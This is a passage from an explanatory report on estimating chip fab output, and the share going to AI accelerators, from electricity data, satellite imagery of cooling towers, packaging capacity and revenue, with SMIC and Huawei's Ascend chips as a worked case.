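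The newspaper checked its account with people who knew about the matter, who said that Huawei ran one of the sites and would make 7 nm phone and AI processors there, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The images supplied the buildings and dates, but the newspaper relied on these people to identify the operator and the product. The two studies aren't fully independent, because the Financial Times quotes Dylan Patel, one of the SemiAnalysis article's three writers. Neither the images nor the sources showed how many chips any of the sites had made.

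### Whether it is running

Steam over a fab's cooling towers means the fab is removing heat, so its clean room and many of its tools are probably on. The fab may not be selling chips, because a fab also gives off heat while it is qualifying a process or waiting for orders.

The heat also changes much less than production does. If the example fab halves its output, its large fixed load keeps electricity use at 850 GWh a year, and the heat it has to remove falls by only 15%, from 114 MW to 97 MW. The weather can change the length of a plume tenfold. To tell full production from half, an analyst would have to measure the heat leaving the towers far more precisely than either Bernstein or Zhang and von Hippel tried to.

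A lack of steam can be more informative. If a fab's towers show no plume in several images taken on cold, damp days, while other towers nearby do, the fab is probably shut down. One image isn't enough, because a site may have other ways of removing heat, and a fab can stop for a few days of maintenance. Bernstein found only about five usable images of Portsmouth a year. That was adequate for a diffusion plant, where restarting a process area takes several months, but so few images could miss a fab shutdown of a week or two.

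Operators can also hide heat and steam, and some have planned to do so from the start. Kurchatov did when he argued for putting the first Soviet plutonium plant beside a lake. Others objected that the lake would help enemy pilots navigate. He replied that the area was full of similar lakes.

The choice removed the steam but produced warm water that nobody could detect from orbit at the time. Landsat-5 images that Zhang and von Hippel reproduce show this water spreading along the lake's eastern edge, up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake in 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in 1993. A fab must also release its heat, but a river or a large lake can dilute it until a satellite can't detect it.

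### How much it could make

Satellite images can show the equipment that limits how many wafers a fab can process, though not the wafers themselves. Old images also show the equipment in place at the time, which a later inspection may not.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses this idea to estimate the power of AI data centres. Analysts first work out what kind of cooling equipment a site has, then count the units and their fans, ideally in images with pixels of 30 cm or less. A statistical model built on the specifications of several hundred cooling products gives the heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas then convert that into power:

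computing power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for the heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its computing power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure calculated from the water flow in a permit. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison, such as the number of chips. It estimates that 80% of its computing power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These results probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some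 of the same reference data.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building that size. At some sites, analysts cannot get a usable count. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of AI chips.

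The same counts would work less well for a fab. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat inside the building and needs little outside air. A fab's chillers also have to treat the air that replaces its exhaust, so its cooling plant has to be larger for the same electricity use, by an amount that depends on the climate. Some of the fab's heat leaves with the exhaust instead of through the cooling plant, and several buildings may share one plant.

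An analyst could correct for much of this by calibrating the method on the TSMC plants in DNV's list, whose purchased electricity can be calculated from their emissions. Counting the fans at those plants in images from 2024 would give a typical number of fans per gigawatt-hour. That ratio would suit fabs in southern China better than fabs in Beijing, where winters are cold and dry. No one appears to have published such a calibration, though it would take little effort.

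If the calibrated method were as accurate as Epoch AI's is for data centres, it would put the 114 MW fab between 81 and 160 MW in most cases. Dividing a year's electricity use at that power by the fab's full-load average of 2,000 kWh per wafer gives a capacity of 360,000 to 700,000 wafers a year, compared with the true 500,000. Actual production would be lower if the fab didn't run full. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't see how fast their fans are turning, so the count doesn't change when a fab is half idle.

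Floor area gives a second estimate of capacity. Zhang used it for China's centrifuge plants, at about 27 SWU per square metre. The example fab processes 500,000 wafers a year. If its clean room is as large as its 40,000-square-metre roof, it processes 12.5 wafers per square metre a year, or 1,000 layers at 80 layers per wafer. The same floor and tools could produce twice as many wafers with 40 layers each.

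Clean-room area is also hard to measure from above. A roof may cover offices and corridors as well as the clean room, and a building may have clean rooms on more than one floor or a clean room left half empty for later expansion. Images taken during construction help because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, a building's internal layout can be visible before the roof goes on. A set of such images could show how many floors a fab has and where the clean room is, but not how many tools the owner later installed.

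The substation also limits how much electricity a site can draw. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. A newer one nearby looked about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed that figure. Epoch AI's method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for the same site.

A fab with a 150 MW substation could draw at most 1,314 GWh in a year. At 2,000 kWh per wafer, that is enough for about 657,000 wafers, 31% more than the example fab makes. The true margin would often be wider, because utilities install spare transformers. The limit also assumes that the fab doesn't generate its own power. Aerial photographs can show whether it does. In April 2025, an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, where the company's permits covered 15.

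## Separating AI chips from other chips

Utility records and satellite images can at best show how many wafers a fab produced. Estimating the share that carried AI chips requires other evidence. In 2025 that share was about a tenth at the most advanced nodes, but it differs between fabs and changes from year to year.

### Why electricity doesn't reveal the product

A phone processor and an AI accelerator made at the same node pass through the same machines in nearly the same order, so a wafer of either takes about the same electricity. An EUV scanner prints a wafer one field at a time, and a field covers at most 858 square millimetres. The H100's main die, at 814 square millimetres, nearly fills a field, while eight phone processors of 100 square millimetres fit in one. The scanner prints about the same number of fields per wafer for both. Etching and deposition machines treat the whole wafer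 at once, so die size makes little difference to them. Defects don't change electricity use either, since a wafer whose chips all fail takes as much as one with no defects.

The accelerator and the phone chip can differ in the number of layers, because designers choose how many levels of wiring a chip has and each level typically takes two masks. TSMC doesn't publish layer counts by product, so the figures below are illustrative and based on an accelerator with two more levels of wiring than the phone chip.

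| | Phone processor | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Mask layers | 80 | 84 |
| Electricity per wafer | 2,000 kWh | 2,100 kWh |
| Dies per wafer, including defective ones | about 600 | about 60 |

A wafer of accelerators probably takes less than 5% more electricity to make than a wafer of phone chips, because the extra levels would be coarse ones that don't need EUV. That difference is smaller than the errors in the estimates, since the two estimates for a 3 nm wafer differ by 15% and the simplest estimate of TSMC's output in 2023 was 40% too high. If TSMC had moved 100,000 wafers from phone chips to accelerators in 2024, its electricity use would have risen by about 10 GWh, or 0.04%.

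Suppose a fab running at full load uses 1,000 GWh in a year and makes only these two products:

E = 2,000 × P + 2,100 × A

P and A are the numbers of phone and accelerator wafers, and E is the year's electricity in kWh. The fab could have made 500,000 phone wafers, 476,000 accelerator wafers, or any mixture in between. It could therefore have made anywhere from zero to 28.6 million accelerator dies.

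Knowing the number of wafers, W, would in principle settle the matter:

A = (E − 2,000 × W) ÷ 100

If the fab processed 490,000 wafers, the equation gives 200,000 accelerator wafers. An electricity reading 1% too high would add 10 GWh and raise that estimate to 300,000, a 50% error, so the method would fail even with an excellent meter.

### How much electricity AI chips take

AI chips account for a small part of the electricity used across the chip supply chain. *Chipping Point* (W., J. et al., 2025), published by Greenpeace East Asia, puts the electricity for making the main Nvidia and AMD accelerators at 984 GWh in 2024, up from 218 GWh in 2023. The 2024 figure is equivalent to about 0.7% of interface's total of 145,595 GWh for 29 chipmakers that year.

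The 984 GWh covers the accelerators' logic wafers, their memory wafers and the base dies under the memory stacks. It includes Nvidia's H100, H200 and first Blackwell chips and AMD's MI300X, but leaves out the chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei design, as well as the ordinary processors and storage in AI servers. The 145,595 GWh is all the energy that the 29 companies reported, including gas and other fuel, for every kind of chip they make, even cheap ones at very old nodes. Counting only electricity would lower that total somewhat and raise the ratio slightly.

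W. and colleagues assigned 376 of the 984 GWh to Taiwan, where TSMC makes the logic dies, and the other 608 GWh to South Korea and Japan, which make the memory. The Taiwanese part was 1.5% of TSMC's electricity use that year. It was 83 GWh in 2023, so AI logic accounted for roughly an eighth of the growth in TSMC's electricity use between the two years.

Neither total has a published update for 2025. A later Greenpeace post on data centres still relies on the 2025 study, and interface's data end in 2024. Figures from Epoch AI allow a rough update. Its estimate of AI's share of advanced wafers, discussed below, implies about 380,000 AI logic wafers in 2025, which would have taken about 770 GWh at 2,000 kWh each. Epoch AI also estimates that spending on the memory in leading AI chips rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025. If the electricity used to make this memory rose in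 proportion, it reached about 1,600 GWh. If the 29 chipmakers' energy use kept growing at its average rate since 2015, it would have been about 161,000 GWh in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025, rough |
|---|---|---|
| AI logic wafers | 376 GWh | 770 GWh |
| AI memory | 608 GWh | 1,600 GWh |
| Total for AI chips | 984 GWh | 2,350 GWh |
| Energy use of 29 chipmakers | 145,595 GWh | 161,000 GWh |
| AI chips as a share | 0.7% | 1.5% |

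The rise is partly due to Epoch AI's figures including Google's and Amazon's chips, which the 2024 total leaves out. Memory prices may also have changed. Even so, 770 GWh is only 2.7% of TSMC's electricity use in 2025, and less than the about 900 GWh that TSMC's energy-saving measures saved that year.

### AI's share of advanced wafers

AI's share looks larger if the analyst counts only the nodes that leading accelerators use. Epoch AI has estimated this share for 3 nm to 5 nm wafers. To find the total supply, it first divides TSMC's quarterly revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI then scales the figure up to include other manufacturers, assuming that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity. This gives a global supply of about 445,000 wafers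 at 3 nm and 640,000 at 5 nm for that quarter.

The research firm SemiAnalysis separately estimated TSMC's 3 nm shipments, and Epoch AI's figures for the four quarters of 2025 are 4% to 13% higher. Both estimates depend on unpublished prices or data, but the gap between them is far smaller than the error in an estimate based on electricity use. An analyst who wants to estimate TSMC's past wafer output should therefore start with its published revenue, though a company under suspicion might not publish its revenue.

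To find AI's part of the supply, Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced and divides by the number of good dies per wafer:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The four designers took about 10% of advanced logic in 2025, up from 7.1% in 2024, according to Epoch AI's annual figures. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together. At the 2025 average share, the four would have taken about 110,000 wafers in the last quarter. The true figure was probably higher, because their spending on components grew throughout the year.

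In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the 2025 share at about 12%, partly because it assumed that fabs finish logic dies about 16 weeks before the chips ship instead of 10. The longer lag matches chips sold in 2025 with an earlier and smaller supply of wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's other data. Epoch AI estimated that the four designers spent $3.1 billion on logic that year, enough for 177,000 wafers at $17,500 each, or 7.1% of its estimate of supply.

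The share also covers only some AI chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* doesn't track Huawei, Meta, Microsoft or several smaller designers. Their wafers fall under "Other", along with Apple's and Qualcomm's.

The number of chips sold can also differ from the number made. US export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with some 600,000 to 700,000 H20 accelerators that had used wafers but brought in no revenue. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. Epoch AI adds both groups back to the sales figures. An analyst who checked a fab's output against sales alone would have missed well over a million chips.

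### From chips to electricity, and back

The 984 GWh estimate runs in the easier direction, from chips to electricity. The researchers estimated how many accelerators of each model companies made, worked out how many wafers those took, and multiplied by the electricity per wafer:

electricity = sum over models of (chips × dies per chip ÷ working dies per wafer × kWh per wafer)

The calculation gives one estimate for each set of inputs. In 2024, the chips took more than 185,000 logic wafers, so the Taiwanese electricity total works out to about 2,000 kWh per wafer. This doesn't confirm the electricity use per wafer, because that figure was an input to the calculation.

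Working backward from electricity use to chip type gives many possible answers. The 376 GWh could equally have made 185,000 wafers of phone processors, laptop chips or network chips, and TSMC's meters did not record it separately from the rest of the 25,550 GWh.

Other estimates that start from company totals have also needed separate evidence to determine the AI share. *Supplementary Information*, a companion to a preprint on AI's carbon emissions in 2024, describes a method that starts from chipmakers' reported emissions. It divides an AI server into 12 modules, such as the accelerator, the memory and the power supply. It assigns a chipmaker's emissions to a module only where public evidence, such as shipment data or a known manufacturing process, connects the two. It leaves the remaining emissions unallocated and does not treat them as zero. The AI share therefore comes entirely from evidence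 about suppliers and products.

De Vries-Gao's *Artificial intelligence* (*Joule*, 2025) also avoids the problem by estimating AI hardware from packaging capacity. Most leading accelerators need a TSMC process called CoWoS, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon called an interposer. TSMC makes interposers on wafers too, so the number of CoWoS wafers limits how many of these accelerators can be made. TSMC said in early 2025 that its CoWoS capacity was "all AI focused".

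Analysts' estimates put the capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia took an estimated 48% of the 2024 total, or about 158,000 wafers. De Vries-Gao set aside 43,000 of these for Blackwell chips, which use a newer version of the process, and assumed that each of the rest held 29 accelerators of the H100's generation:

115,059 wafers × 29 = 3.34 million accelerators

The same method gives 301,000 Blackwell chips and 393,000 AMD chips. Some of these results rest on weaker inputs. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected 14 Blackwell chips per wafer, but de Vries-Gao used seven to be cautious, so the true number of Blackwell chips could be twice as high. He also left out the 43% of the two years' capacity that went to other companies, mainly for Google's chips, because he didn't know the chips' dimensions. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024,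 18% more than his figure.

De Vries-Gao had also written the method behind the 984 GWh, in which two errors nearly cancel. Greenpeace's appendix assumes that TSMC packaged 480,000 wafers in 2024, which applies the highest monthly rate expected by the end of the year to all 12 months. It also assumes only nine H100s per wafer. The Joule commentary uses about a third less capacity and three times as many chips per wafer, yet the two sources' combined totals for Nvidia and AMD are almost identical, at 4.01 million and 4.03 million accelerators.

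The appendix set the numbers for most models from reported shipments and assigned the remaining packaging capacity to the H200, which came to 1.3 million units. With 29 chips per wafer instead of nine, the H200 figure would have been more than 8 million. Because the H200 is assigned whatever capacity is left over, the agreement between the totals is no evidence that either set of inputs is right. But packaging capacity is still a much better starting point than a fab's electricity use, because AI chips take up almost all of the packaging capacity.

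### A hard case: SMIC and Huawei

Packaging data from Taiwan don't cover China's own production. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips for Huawei, which uses them in phones and in its Ascend AI accelerators. Huawei publishes little about its output, and Epoch AI's separate dataset of chip sales includes it only with significant uncertainty. An estimate from SMIC's electricity would be

Ascend dies = company electricity × advanced share ÷ kWh per wafer × Ascend share × working dies per wafer

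An analyst should start from SMIC's reported company-wide electricity use. Here, a rough range based on its shipments stands in for that figure. SMIC reported shipping about 8 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in 2024, or 3.6 million 12-inch equivalents. Making them would have taken 2,500 GWh at 700 kWh per 12-inch wafer, which is about right for 28 nm, or 5,000 GWh at 1,400 kWh, which is close to TSMC's 2022 average. Using this range to estimate wafer output would be circular because it is calculated from wafer shipments, but SMIC's reported total would replace only this term in the calculation.

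SMIC's advanced share is largely a guess, because the company no longer breaks down its revenue by node. The electricity used per wafer is better known. The modeled figure is 1,480 kWh per wafer for 7 nm with EUV, and SMIC must use more because it relies on multiple patterning. How SMIC divides its advanced wafers between phone processors and Ascend chips is a trade secret.

The Ascend 910B, Huawei's main accelerator in 2024, reportedly has a die of about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest Ascend chips had reached about 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that yields of 50% to 85% are typical for advanced nodes in general. A yield of 20% to 50% at SMIC would give 16 to 40 working dies per wafer.

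| Term | Low output | High output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company electricity | 2,500 GWh | 5,000 GWh | 2.0 |
| Share of it used by 7 nm-class lines | 5% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Electricity per wafer | 2,200 kWh | 1,480 kWh | 1.5 |
| Share of those wafers for Ascend | 5% | 60% | 12.0 |
| Working dies per wafer | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Ascend dies | 45,000 | 20 million | about 450 |

The bottom row assumes that every term is at its worst value in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Writing r for each ratio in the table, the combined uncertainty on either side of the middle is a factor of

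exp(√(sum of (½ × ln r)²)) = 5.0

The middle of the range is about 960,000 dies, so the estimate runs from roughly 190,000 to 4.8 million.

The Financial Times article put Huawei's 2024 production of the 910B at 200,000 chips. It reported that Huawei planned to make another 300,000 in 2025, along with 100,000 of the 910C, which would take 500,000 dies because each 910C has two. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. All of these figures fall near the bottom of the estimated range. The range also includes figures ten times as high, so it can't be used to confirm or contradict any of them.

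Knowing SMIC's total electricity consumption exactly would reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of 5.0 to 4.8. If an inspector counted every 7 nm-class wafer, which would replace the first three terms, the factor would still be 3.8. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the yield and from the split between phones and accelerators.

Some of Huawei's accelerators also contain dies that SMIC didn't make. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. If each wafer gave 60 working dies, that production took about 33,000 wafers and 50 GWh. This is roughly 0.1% of TSMC's electricity use in 2023 and 2024 combined, too little to detect from its power bills. With these dies, Huawei could also sell more accelerators in a given year than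 SMIC's output would allow.

Memory gives a tighter limit on AI chip production than electricity does. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese companies in December 2024, enough for 1.75 million Ascend 910Bs at four stacks each.

### Where a ceiling is useful

If SMIC used 5,000 GWh at 1,480 kWh per wafer, with a yield of 85% and Ascend dies on every wafer, it could have made at most 230 million dies. That is more than a thousand times the reported output for 2024, so this ceiling adds nothing to what is known without electricity data.

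Metering only the advanced lines would lower the ceiling, but not by enough. Even if those lines used 125 GWh, the lowest value in the table, the ceiling would still be 5.7 million dies.

Electricity use sets only a loose upper limit on AI chip production because a modern fab can make many chips with little electricity. Making a million Ascend dies takes about 15,000 wafers and 22 GWh at 85% yield. At 40% yield, it takes 46 GWh, equivalent to a steady load of about 5 MW for a year. At a large foundry that also makes other chips, weather-related changes in electricity use could mask that amount.

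Electricity records are more useful for a small line, provided the meter covers the whole line and the owner has no separate source of power. If a pilot line used 10 GWh in a year, it could have made at most 460,000 Ascend dies, so a claim that it made a million would be false. Governments and companies sometimes have reasons to exaggerate output, for instance to persuade others that export controls have failed. The same limit could show that a suspected secret line was too small to matter.

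The ceiling is also informative at a fab that makes one main product at one node. For example, a line that makes only Ascend dies and uses 50 GWh has a ceiling of 1.35 million dies, assuming 1,480 kWh per wafer and a 50% yield. If it actually uses 1,800 kWh per wafer and its yield is 40%, it made 890,000 dies, so the ceiling is about 1.5 times the true number. At a foundry where AI chips take a tenth of the wafers, the same errors would make the ceiling about 15 times the true number of AI dies.

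To use the ceiling this way, inspectors need to know that the line is dedicated to one product. A company could show them its masks, since each design needs its own set, or let them inspect wafers leaving the line. They would learn far more from either check than from the electricity use.

### The enrichment conditions, applied to fabs

Reeves estimated the power reaching Verkh-Neyvinsk with a margin of 15%. A utility's readings for a single fab would be more precise, but an outsider studying China may have only SMIC's company-wide total. Finding one advanced line from that total would be harder than finding one plant from Reeves's photograph.

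Fabs run as steadily as gaseous diffusion plants did, and their start dates are easier to find than that of the Soviet uranium enrichment plant at Tomsk, because satellites now photograph construction sites every few days.

The electricity needed per unit of output is about as well known for a leading fab as it was for diffusion, provided the figure is for the right year. It is less certain for SMIC, because its process has no well-documented equivalent elsewhere. Electricity use tracks output less closely in fabs than it did in diffusion, because fabs have a large fixed load.

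When a fab's yield rises from 20% to 40%, it makes twice as many working chips from the same wafers, with no change in electricity use. An estimate based on electricity would miss this increase, much as the CIA missed centrifuges. Outsiders usually learn about yield from leaks, as they did with Huawei.

Fabs most clearly fail the condition that a plant makes only one product. Counting all advanced wafers as AI chips in 2025 would have overstated AI chip production by a factor of about ten. Applying a fixed share would not correct this, because Epoch AI's estimate of the AI share of advanced wafers rose from 7.1% to about 10% in a single year.

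Separating AI chips from other chips may become easier. Nvidia's next generation of accelerators, Rubin, moves to 3 nm, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced capacity. If AI chips filled half of a fab's wafers, assuming that they filled all of them would overstate their number by only a factor of two. In past years, though, the share was small, and an agreement's starting count would have to include the chips made in those years.
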